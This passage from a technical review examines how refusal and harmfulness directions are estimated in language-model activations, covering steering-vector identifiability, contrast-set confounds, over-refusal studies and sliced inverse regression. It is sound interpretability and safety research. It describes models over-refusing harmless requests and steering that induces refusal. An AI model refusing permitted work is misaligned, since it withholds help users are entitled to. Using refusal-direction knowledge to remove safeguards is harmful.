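Suppose, for example, that the third of three coordinates always equals the sum of the first two, so that $u = (1,1,-1)$, and that the label depends on $x_1$. The direction $(1,0,0)$ scores each activation by $x_1$, and the direction $(0,-1,1)$ scores it by $x_3 - x_2$, which equals $x_1$. The two directions are therefore identical as probes, even though they are orthogonal.

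Park, Park and Ahn (2025) prove in *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data* that this happens whenever the coordinates are proportions that add up to one. Any coordinate equals one minus the sum of the others, so deleting it loses no information. The remaining coordinates therefore span a sufficient subspace no matter which one is deleted, and the intersection of all these subspaces is zero. The same argument applies to models such as GPT-2, which subtract the average of the coordinates from each activation before a layer processes it. The centred coordinates add up to zero, so each of them is again redundant.

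The remedy is to search only the directions in which activations vary. Chiaromonte and Cook show that these directions make up the column space of $\Sigma_x$. The earlier conditions apply within that space. In the example, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,-1,1)$ have the same projection onto it, $(2/3,\,-1/3,\,1/3)$, and this is the only direction there that reproduces the score. For data that are proportions, Park and colleagues use a different restriction, so that the reduced data can also be interpreted as proportions.

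A restriction of this kind makes the answer unique only by convention, and the subspace it picks out may not be the one the model uses. The model's later layers might depend on $x_1$ or on $x_3 - x_2$, and no prompt could reveal which, but an intervention could. Adding $(1,0,0)$ to an activation changes $x_1$ but not $x_3 - x_2$. This is informative because it produces an activation that no prompt produces, but it also means that the model is responding to an input unlike any it normally processes.

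The sample covariance can lack full rank even if the activations fill the space. With 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, the estimated within-class covariance has rank at most 254, so in a model with $d = 4096$ the sample leaves the central direction undetermined in at least 3,842 dimensions. More prompts would remove this deficiency, but not one imposed by the architecture.

### What interventions can determine

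Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that interventions leave an ambiguity of their own. Let $o(x,v,\alpha)$ be the model's logits, the scores it gives every token in its vocabulary, after a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the activation on prompt $x$. For small $\alpha$,

$$o(x,v,\alpha) \approx o(x,0,0) + \alpha J(x)\,v,$$

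where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The null space of $J(x)$ consists of all vectors $v_0$ with $J(x)v_0 = 0$. For any such vector,

$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)v + J(x)v_0 = J(x)v,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. Proposition 1 of the paper concludes that infinitely many steering vectors, pointing in different directions, are equivalent to any given one.

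The algebra is correct, but the component of a vector orthogonal to the null space is still identified, since two vectors have the same effect exactly when these components agree. For example, if the later layers depend only on the first of two coordinates, then $(1,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,-5)$ all steer identically, and all three have a first coordinate of 1. Choosing the shortest of all the equivalent vectors gives a unique answer, $(1,0)$, which lies along the read-out direction. The proposition also doesn't affect the difference of means as a description of the activations, because the class means determine it whatever the later layers do.

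A more serious gap is that the proof takes $v_0$ from the null space of a single Jacobian but concludes that $v$ and $v + v_0$ are equivalent on every prompt. But $J(x)$ changes with $x$, so $v_0$ would have to lie in the null space of $J(x)$ for every prompt $x$. Suppose the output is one number, and its Jacobian is $(1,0)$ on one prompt and $(0,1)$ on another. Each null space is one-dimensional, but they share only the zero vector, so the two prompts together determine $v$ completely.

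The last layer of a real model shows the same pattern. Llama and Qwen models rescale the final activation to a fixed length before they compute the logits, so scaling the activation has practically no effect on them, and the activation lies in the null space of the Jacobian of the logits at that point. This null direction changes with the prompt, so it doesn't give a single vector that a researcher could add on every prompt without effect.

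Nothing in the architecture guarantees a shared null space at the middle layers either. The Jacobian has one row for each vocabulary token and one column for each activation dimension. Both models in the study have many more tokens than dimensions, so the Jacobian could have full rank and no null space. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that equivalence over many prompts requires the null spaces for individual prompts to overlap. They assume this overlap on the grounds that all prompts affect the same output dimensions, but they do not compute a Jacobian to check.

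Venkatesh and Kurapath instead compute the covariance of the activations on 200 prompts. They count the singular values above 0.01 and treat the remaining dimensions as the null space. At the middle layer they find an effective rank of 59 for Llama-3.1 8B and 127 for Qwen2.5 3B. A covariance from 200 prompts has rank at most 199, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as null regardless of their effect on the output. The paper gives a null fraction of 94 per cent, which is below this minimum and does not follow from the stated rank. Moving an activation along a direction in which activations hardly vary can also have a large effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath list the unverified link between the covariance and the Jacobian among their limitations.

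For refusal, the shared null space could be measured directly. If the output is the log-odds of refusal, $f$, the Jacobian is a single gradient, and a vector $u$ is null on every prompt exactly when the average of $(\nabla f(x)^{\top}u)^2$ over the prompts is zero. If the prompts cover the relevant range of activations, the vectors that meet this condition are those orthogonal to the read-out subspace. The read-out subspace is therefore identifiable from gradients, even though a steering vector is not identifiable from its effects.

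### The experiments on steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim on the outputs of the two models by steering for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the activation differences over 50 contrast pairs at the middle layer to get a steering vector $v$. They then added random unit vectors orthogonal to $v$ and used classifiers to score the resulting text on 100 new prompts. They compared these scores with those for $v$ alone using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean $d$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

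These values are about as small as they could be, because sampling noise alone gives an average absolute $d$ of about 0.11 between two sets of 100 scores from the same distribution, if the scores are independent. Either a null space or a perturbation too small to matter would explain the result. The random vectors were scaled to length one, but the paper doesn't state that $v$ was too. If $v$ had length 10, adding a unit vector at right angles would turn it by less than 6° and lengthen it by half a per cent.

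Another possibility is that steering with $v$ had little effect. If steering barely changes the classifier scores, any two vectors will look equivalent. To rule this out, a study needs a positive control that compares steering with no steering on the same prompts and classifiers. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot scores for strengths from 0 to 3, but they don't report an effect size for steering relative to no steering.

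A second experiment suggests that the steering was weak. They compared each $v$ with the first principal component of the activations, the direction of greatest variance. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but $d$ stayed below 0.27 in absolute value in all ten combinations of trait and model. They conclude that very different vectors can be equivalent. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because the variance is the same whichever way it points. If adding the component raised a trait substantially, adding its negative should lower it, so some of the ten cases should have shown large differences. The small differences are most easily explained if the effects of both vectors were close to zero.

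The most informative test, in an appendix, used a perturbation $v_\perp$ of the same length as $v$ and measured the distance between logit vectors. Adding $v_\perp$ to $v$ moved the logits 54 to 84 per cent as far as steering itself did in Llama, and 85 to 105 per cent as far in Qwen. A vector in the null space would hardly have moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the perturbation moved the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector of equal length did, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. However, geometry alone would give a ratio near 0.71, because $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ are one length of $v$ apart, while $v$ and an unrelated vector of equal length are about $\sqrt2$ lengths apart. Qwen's ratios, 0.67 to 0.73, match this. Llama's are lower, so it may be somewhat insensitive to random directions, but those directions are far from forming a null space.

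Equivalence also weakened in a test with different kinds of prompts, where $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The authors attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores, but higher variance makes $d$ smaller for the same difference in means.

The proposition is still a useful warning that a successful intervention with one vector does not show that the whole vector matters, or that no other vector would have the same effect. The experiments do not establish how large this ambiguity is, and none of them involved refusal.

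### Assumptions that make directions recoverable

Several theorems prove that directions in a language model are identifiable, each by assuming something about how concepts give rise to text or activations. The broadest starts from next-token prediction itself. Let $h(x)$ be the final activation and $g(y)$ the output weights of token $y$. The model's probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(y_j \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = h(x)^{\top}\big(g(y_j) - g(y_0)\big).$$

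If $d$ tokens $y_j$ have linearly independent weight differences, we can solve these equations for $h(x)$. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) combine this result with a model in which hidden discrete concepts generate the text. They prove that $h(x)$ is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text so far.

The approximation requires that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the concepts' probabilities differ little among the chosen tokens. Even then, the theorem does not let anyone recover a single concept. It uses one log-probability for each combination of concept values, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations. A linear map from that many log-probabilities to 4,096 activation dimensions has no inverse. The theorem also describes the last layer of a model that predicts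 text perfectly, whereas researchers usually look for refusal at earlier layers of models that have had further training.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, assume that $r$ concepts differ on average between safe and unsafe behaviour, and that their directions span the subspace to be recovered. A single difference of means gives only one vector in that subspace, so it misses $r-1$ dimensions however large the sample. They measure the error as the Frobenius norm of the difference between the projection matrices onto the estimated and true subspaces, which is exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$ when there is no sampling noise. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, can recover all $r$ dimensions under their assumptions. But these assumptions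 include most of what a researcher would want to establish, namely that each concept has its own entry in the dictionary and that the entry's direction is already close to the concept's true direction.

The remaining results rely on how the data vary. In the simplest case, concepts combine linearly, so an activation is $z = Ac$, where the vector $c$ holds the values of the concepts. If two texts differ only in concept $k$, their activations differ by a multiple of the $k$th column of $A$, so one such pair is enough to find the concept's direction. Such a pair is the closest thing in text to an intervention on a known concept. These pairs are hard to write because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart usually differ in other ways as well.

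*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) uses several datasets, called environments, instead of matched pairs. One dataset is unfiltered. Each of the others favours examples in which certain concepts are close to chosen values, with normally distributed error in the selection. Identifying $n$ concepts takes $n+2$ datasets, far fewer than in earlier theorems, which required about one per dimension of the representation. For any two concepts A and B, at least one dataset must also select for A but not B.

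For harmfulness and refusal, $n = 2$ and four datasets can suffice: one unfiltered, one selected for a level of harmfulness, one selected for a strength of refusal, and one selected for both at new levels. The theorem guarantees recovery of each concept's value on each text, up to shift and scale. That is enough for a monitor, but steering also needs a displacement. The experiments do not show that the theorem's conditions hold in a language model. The synthetic experiments had at most eight hidden dimensions, and the language model experiment, on LLaMA 7B, assumed that truthfulness was already linear and studied no other concept.

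Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, start from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, but not all of them. They assume that concepts combine linearly, that the varying concepts have linearly independent directions, and that the changes in the data span all of these concepts. Under these assumptions, the differences between the paired texts' activations determine the subspace that the concept directions span, but not the individual directions. This is the same ambiguity of basis as before.

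Joshi and colleagues use sparsity to choose among the descriptions that reproduce the differences. They select the one in which the fewest concepts change per pair on average. Replacing the true concepts with mixtures of them always increases this number if two further conditions hold. First, the amounts of change must vary continuously, which rules out strictly yes-or-no concepts. Second, for each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must together change all the others. If only harmfulness and refusal vary, some pairs must change harmfulness alone and others refusal alone. A contrast set in which the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one contains no pairs of either kind.

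On Gemma-2 2B, they measured how well the recovered dimensions correlate with the true concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. On word pairs built to contain correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a standard sparse autoencoder. On refusal it scored 0.62, hardly better than the standard autoencoder's 0.61 and well below the 0.90 of a linear probe trained on the labels. The refusal pairs came from an existing steering dataset, which was not designed to make the underlying concepts vary separately.

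## Building the contrast set

Few researchers design their contrast sets to vary harmfulness and refusal separately. The prompts and labels determine which vector an estimator converges to. Collecting more prompts of the same kind brings the estimate closer to that vector, even if it is not the one the researcher wanted.

### Labelling by content or by response

A researcher can label a prompt by its content (harmful or harmless) or by the model's response (refused or answered). For simplicity, suppose harmful content shifts the mean activation by a vector $\theta$, a coming refusal shifts it by $\rho$, and these shifts add. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of harmful and harmless prompts that the model refuses, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the shares of refused and answered prompts that are harmful. As the sample grows, the difference of means converges to a different vector depending on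 which label defines the groups.

| Groups compared | Limit of the difference of means |
|---|---|
| Harmful minus harmless | $\theta + (p_1-p_0)\,\rho$ |
| Refused minus answered | $\rho + (q_1-q_0)\,\theta$ |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | $\theta + \rho$ |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | $\rho$ |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | $\rho$ |
| Answered harmful minus answered harmless | $\theta$ |

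For example, suppose the contrast set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the model refuses 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Both bracketed differences are 0.9. If $\theta$ and $\rho$ are equally long and at right angles, labelling by content gives $\theta + 0.9\rho$ and labelling by response gives $\rho + 0.9\theta$. These vectors are only 6° apart, but the first is 42° from $\theta$ and the second is 42° from $\rho$. If the model instead refuses 17 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, the two vectors are 52° apart, and the one from labelling by content is within 10° of $\theta$.

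In one test, Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3 refused about 17 per cent of even the most severe requests, while Llama-3.1 8B refused nine out of ten. The same prompts and formula can therefore estimate mostly harmfulness in one model and a mix of harmfulness and refusal in another.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. The two directions had a cosine of 0.977 when both came from overlapping groups of prompts at the last token of the request. The cosine was 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at that token and a refusal direction from further downstream. Depending on which figure they reported, someone who reported only one could conclude that harmfulness and refusal are the same thing in this model or that they are almost unrelated.

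### Harmfulness and refusal at two tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the two rarer groups, harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, to find out what the activations at a given token encode. At each layer of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models, they computed one mean activation for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless requests. They then measured which mean the rarer cases were closer to.

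At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Answered harmful requests were closer to refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests were closer to answered harmless ones. At the last token of the chat template, both results were reversed, so activations grouped by whether the model refused. Of the neighbouring positions the researchers checked, the last token of the request was the only one where activations grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

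They concede that the result at the template token has another explanation. The model may have estimated the harmfulness of the rarer requests incorrectly, and the activations at that token could still encode that estimate.

The researchers steered models with a harmfulness direction, taken at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction, taken at the last token of the template. Each was the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and in Llama-2 the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, because a judgement of harm calls for the answer "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse favours "No".

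On harmless requests, as described earlier, only the harmfulness direction had much effect on the answer. Harmful requests are a more informative test of the refusal direction, because a direction with no effect at all would also have left the answer to harmless requests at "No". On harmful requests, the model answers "Certainly" before any intervention. In the researchers' examples, adding the refusal direction changed this answer to "No", as did subtracting the harmfulness direction. The refusal direction therefore had the opposite effect to a stronger judgement of harm. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the direction may simply promote words that mean refusal.

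The cosine of 0.1 is weaker evidence than the steering, because it compares activations at two different tokens, and a model could encode one property along different directions at different tokens. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly checked this in *HARC* by computing both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and then a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the model's responses. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1 8B, the two harmfulness directions were aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly orthogonal. A change of token alone would not produce this pattern. Around layer 12, however, all four directions lay close to a single axis. They found a similar structure in five model families.

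Attempts to reproduce the steering result have been less successful. In Reblitz-Richardson's version, adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. With a fixed vector length and random directions as a control, however, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers in Llama.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) scores requests on a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, both built at the same two tokens, and finds that the two scores move together. On the refusal direction, refused requests score 6.3 to 8.3 standard deviations and answered ones 2.5 to 3.1, and the harmfulness direction separates the two groups in the same way. The harmfulness direction may partly reflect whether the model refuses, or the refused requests may have been more blatantly harmful. By contrast, *The Geometry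 of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports weak cosines between harmfulness directions and directions for whether an attack succeeds. Harmfulness and refusal are probably distinct in the later layers of several models, but the degree of separation varies too much to assume it for a new model.

### Differences in topic

A difference in topic between the groups biases the difference of means in the same way as the difference in formality considered earlier. Let $\delta$ now be the mean shift due to harmfulness alone, and let $b$ be the average difference in topic along a unit vector $u$. Then

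$$\mathrm{E}[r] = \delta + b\,u$$

at every sample size. If $u$ is at right angles to $\delta$, the limit is off by an angle whose tangent is $b/\lVert\delta\rVert$. A topic shift half as long as the harmfulness shift rotates the direction by 27°, and one of equal length by 45°.

Other estimators have the same problem. For Gaussian classes with a common covariance $\Sigma$, the central direction becomes $\Sigma^{-1}(\delta + bu)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight on topic if topics vary widely within each class. But if every harmful prompt is about weapons and every harmless one is about cooking, topic hardly varies within each class, and no method that uses only these labels can separate it from harmfulness. Gradients of the model's own refusal don't use the labels, but the researcher still evaluates them at activations that depend on the choice of prompts.

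Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a difference. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topic clusters. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single cluster. They computed a steering vector from each set by taking the mean activation for the target concept and subtracting the average of all the concepts' means. A language model graded the steered text from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

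On the skewed set, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and its score fell 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306. If the topic direction was at right angles to the true concept shift, that cosine implies a topic shift about 1.6 times as long as the concept shift. Deleting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, which confirms that topic caused the loss, but this correction requires knowing the topic direction. The researchers' own method needs no topic labels. It projects the vector onto directions in which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. The projected vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, which is 88 per cent of its score on the balanced set.

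None of the ten concepts was refusal. The projection uses the other concepts to identify which directions the concepts share, so the method may recover less in a refusal study with one harmful and one harmless group, which has only one comparison class.

Refusal studies seldom balance topics between the two groups of prompts. Researchers often take the groups from different datasets, as Arditi and colleagues did. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts 450 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, with 450 from Alpaca. Chua and colleagues contrast AdvBench with UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations.

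*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), reports measurements on Gemma-2 9B in which changing the source of the prompts moved the direction much further than resampling them did. Directions from random samples of 32 refused harmful and 32 answered harmless prompts had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 (16° to 23°) with the direction from the full pool of nearly 20,000. Against a direction built from XSTest, a dataset whose harmless prompts imitate harmful ones, the average cosine was 0.70 (46°).

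A probe on the earliest layers can reveal this kind of bias. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained probes to distinguish refused harmful requests from refused harmless ones. The probes were very accurate from the first layer of Llama-3.1 8B onwards. One layer is very unlikely to be enough to detect whether a request is dangerous. The researchers suggest that the early probes may have picked up surface differences, since the two kinds of request came from different datasets.

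### Kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that require abilities they lack, or that treat them as a person. Joad and colleagues built 11 contrast sets from four datasets, covering these requests and several kinds of harmful ones. For Gemma-2 9B, the cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Sampling error does not explain the differences, because repeated estimates within a category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. The directions for safety-related refusals were closer to one another than to the rest.

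A cosine near 0.5 is hard to interpret here because all but one of the contrast sets used harmless prompts from the same pool. Let $a$ and $b$ be the mean activations for two kinds of refused request, and $c$ the mean for the harmless pool. If the three means are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between $a-c$ and $b-c$ is exactly 0.5. This can happen even if the two kinds of request have nothing in common except that both differ from the harmless pool. Giving each category its own matched harmless prompts would remove this shared reference point.

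Steering provides better evidence that the directions have both a common part and a specific part. Adding almost any of the 11 directions strongly enough made three models refuse both harmful and harmless requests, but the reasons they gave depended on the contrast set. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person and asked it how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. In a test of 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals with this direction cited its own limitations, whereas directions from several of the safety categories produced only refusals on safety grounds. Llama-3 8B showed the pattern less clearly.

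The harmfulness direction also varies between categories of risk. Zhao and colleagues found that it varied more than the refusal direction did, and *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* reports that the subcategories do not converge to a single direction in OLMo-3 7B. A contrast set dominated by one category yields an estimate of that category's direction, and pooling several categories gives an average weighted by their shares of the set.

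Over-refusal, in which a language model declines a harmless request, offers a test of the additive model in the table above. If the additive model were right, the difference in activations between refused and answered prompts would have the same direction for harmful prompts as for harmless ones. On Gemma-2 9B, Joad and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.28 between the two directions, although repeated estimates of each direction agreed with cosines of 0.86 and 0.77. Either the language model represents the two kinds of refusal differently, or the refused and answered prompts differ in other ways. The harmful requests a model answers may be milder than those it refuses, and the harmless requests it refuses probably sound more dangerous than those it answers.

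Maskey and colleagues studied over-refusal in tasks such as translating or classifying a sentence with sensitive content. They computed one direction from refused harmful requests and another from refused harmless ones, each relative to answered harmless requests. In Llama-3.1 8B the cosine between them was 0.41 at layer 17. This comparison was confounded by task, because all 48 over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis, while the 157 answered requests came from five tasks. Within a single task, refused and answered requests lay closer together than in the pooled data.

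With twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, the cosine rose to 0.67 in Llama and was 0.90 in Gemma-3 4B. The claim that over-refusal takes a different direction in each task also had less support in Gemma-3. In Llama, a single direction accounted for 80 per cent of the harmful-refusal directions and 47 per cent of the over-refusal ones, compared with 74 and 67 per cent in Gemma-3. Joad and colleagues had found a cosine of about 0.10 for the same pair of contrasts in Gemma-2 9B. The models, layers and prompts all differ, so no one can yet say which of them accounts for the range from 0.10 to 0.90.

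### Choosing the prompts, the layer and the token

Matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt share their topic, length and format, set $b$ to zero for every property they share. They also let a researcher measure the effect of one property at a time. *EmoRSS*, for example, adds a statement of distress to requests without changing their content. On average, this moved harmless requests towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.21 in Qwen3 8B, and hardly moved harmful ones. However, matched pairs take a lot of work to write and tend to cover a narrower range of requests. The edits can also introduce a new difference, for example if the harmless version always lacks a violent verb.

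Separate pools are easy to collect and cover a wide range of prompts, and they suit a monitor if they resemble the traffic it will process. Researchers who use them should at least balance topic and format between the groups, and repeat the estimate with a harmless pool from another source. If the direction changes a lot, much of the original estimate probably came from differences between the datasets.

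Separating harmfulness from refusal requires all four combinations of content and response. With equal numbers in each, $p_1-p_0$ and $q_1-q_0$ are both zero, so under the additive model each labelling recovers its own vector. When the numbers are unequal, a researcher can average the two differences within content groups,

$$\hat\rho = \tfrac12\big[(\bar x_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \bar x_{\text{harmful, answered}}) + (\bar x_{\text{harmless, refused}} - \bar x_{\text{harmless, answered}})\big],$$

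where each $\bar x$ is a group's mean activation. The rarer groups then limit the precision. Maskey and colleagues obtained 233 over-refusals from their 3,725 prompts, and 155 of those came from one task, listing the keywords of a passage.

The best layer depends on the purpose. In Llama-3.1 8B, a researcher who wants to distinguish harmfulness from refusal should look at layers 20 to 28, since Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were closest around layer 12. Very early layers mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, and very late layers mostly reflect the choice of the first word of the response. Choosing the layer and position with the best result makes a direction look better than it is, so the final test needs prompts that weren't used to make that choice.

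The last token of the request is the natural position for measuring whether the model represents the content as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations there. Using Qwen2's activations, it recognised 75 per cent of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion, while the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3 recognised 17.8 per cent. But this token differs from prompt to prompt. If harmful prompts end in a full stop more often than harmless ones, that alone will make the activations of the two groups differ.

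The last tokens of the template, where researchers usually look for refusal, avoid this problem because they are the same for every prompt. But activations vary in far fewer dimensions there than at tokens of the request. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance. The ratio equals $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ dimensions. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the template token in four models, and more than 33 at request tokens in the three models for which Reblitz-Richardson reports it.

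Unrelated directions can have cosines far above the $1/\sqrt{d}$ baseline when there are so few effective dimensions. In Llama-3.1 8B, 5 per cent of random comparisons at this position exceeded 0.51. Maskey and colleagues reported a cosine of 0.41 between harmful refusal and over-refusal at a similar position in the same model, so their value may be no higher than chance.

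## Estimating from class means and covariances

Once a researcher has fixed the prompts, the layer and the token, the data are two clouds of activations, one for each label. The difference of means uses only their centres. It is closely related to sliced inverse regression (Li, 1991), whose theory explains when the difference of means recovers the central subspace and when it can't.

### Sliced inverse regression

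Predicting a label from thousands of coordinates is hard. Sliced inverse regression reverses the problem and describes how the average activation changes with the label, which takes only averages and one covariance matrix. The procedure in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* amounts to these steps:

1. Slice the prompts by label. A graded label, such as a harmfulness rating, has to be cut into ranges, but with a class label each class is already a slice.
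2. Average the activations in each slice $s$ to get $\bar x_s$, and subtract the overall mean $\bar x$.
3. Whiten the averages: $\bar z_s = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}(\bar x_s - \bar x)$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the activations together. In whitened coordinates, activations have variance 1 in every direction.
4. Form the matrix $V = \sum_s \rho_s\, \bar z_s \bar z_s^{\top}$, where $\rho_s$ is the share of prompts in slice $s$, and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
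5. Multiply each eigenvector by $\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$ to get a direction in the original coordinates.

With two labels, the answer has a closed form. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful prompts, $\delta$ the difference between the class means and $a = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}\delta$. The harmful mean lies $(1-\pi)\delta$ from the overall mean and the harmless mean lies $-\pi\delta$ from it, so

$$V = \pi(1-\pi)^2\,aa^{\top} + (1-\pi)\pi^2\,aa^{\top} = \pi(1-\pi)\,aa^{\top}.$$

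This matrix has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, $a$, and step 5 turns it into $\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta$. The covariance within the classes, $\Sigma$, gives the same direction, because $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\delta\delta^{\top}$ and therefore

$$\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

So with a yes-or-no label, sliced inverse regression returns only one direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, however many prompts there are. Without the whitening in steps 3 and 5, the matrix is $\pi(1-\pi)\delta\delta^{\top}$ and the method returns $\delta$, the difference of means.

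The direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is also Fisher's linear discriminant, which maximises the variance between the classes relative to the variance within them. *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2019) uses this equivalence to apply results about sliced inverse regression to discriminant analysis.

Using $h$ slices gives at most $h-1$ directions, because the weighted slice averages sum to zero once the overall mean is subtracted. A researcher who rated prompts on five levels of harmfulness could find up to four. Cook and Forzani (2008), in *Likelihood-based Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, tend to use between 5 and 15 slices for a continuous response and report that the exact number rarely matters.

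### The linearity and coverage conditions

Let the columns of $B$ form a basis of the central subspace. The linearity condition is that

$$\mathrm{E}[x \mid B^{\top}x] = c + A\,B^{\top}x$$

for some vector $c$ and matrix $A$. In words, among prompts with the same central components, the average of every other coordinate is a linear function of those components. To see why this matters, suppose that $x$ has mean zero. Then

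$$\mathrm{E}[x\mid Y] = \mathrm{E}\big[\,\mathrm{E}[x\mid B^{\top}x]\,\big|\,Y\big] = \Sigma_x B\,(B^{\top}\Sigma_x B)^{-1}\,\mathrm{E}[B^{\top}x\mid Y].$$

The first equality holds because the label adds no information about $x$ once $B^{\top}x$ is known, and the second because the linear function must be the least-squares fit. Every class mean is therefore $\Sigma_x$ times a vector in the central subspace. Multiplying by $\Sigma_x^{-1}$ recovers that vector, which is why the method whitens.

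The condition fails in the following example. Let $x_1$ be standard normal, let $x_2 = x_1^2$ plus independent noise of variance 2, and let a prompt count as harmful when $x_1 > 1$. Only $x_1$ matters for the label, so the central direction is $(1,0)$. But $x_2$ depends nonlinearly on $x_1$, and the means of both variables differ between the classes by the same amount, 1.81. The difference of means therefore points along $(1,1)$, which is 45° off. The covariance $\Sigma_x$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so whitening gives $(1, 0.25)$, which is still 14° off even with unlimited data.

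Normal and other elliptical distributions satisfy the linearity condition. According to the tutorial, the condition usually holds approximately in high dimensions, because most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly normal. That argument is weaker for refusal, because it covers most projections but not all, and because activations at the template token have only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions in Reblitz-Richardson's measurements.

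Even when linearity holds, the class means may reveal only part of the central subspace. The coverage condition rules this out by requiring that

$$\mathrm{span}\big\{\Sigma_x^{-1}\big(\mathrm{E}[x\mid Y=y]-\mathrm{E}[x]\big)\ \text{for all } y\big\} = \text{the central subspace}.$$

With two labels, the left-hand side has at most one dimension, so the condition can hold only if the central subspace also has at most one. The condition fails completely when the response is symmetric about zero. Suppose $x_1$ is standard normal and the label is 1 exactly when $|x_1| > 1$. Then $x_1$ determines the label, but its mean is zero in both classes and $\delta = 0$.

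The formula's output does not show when this happens. The two sample means always differ a little, so normalising their difference still gives a vector of length one, but sampling noise determines its direction.

### When whitening makes no difference

For two Gaussian classes with a common covariance $\Sigma$, the difference of means is unbiased for the central subspace exactly when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, because $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \delta/e$ is equivalent to $\Sigma\delta = e\,\delta$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter condition, that the class covariances are equal and spherical. This is sufficient but not necessary, since $\delta$ only has to lie along a principal axis of the within-class spread, and the variances along the other axes can differ arbitrarily.

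How large can the bias get? If the variance along the widest axis is $\kappa$ times the variance along the narrowest, the cosine between $\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ can be as low as

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa}.$$

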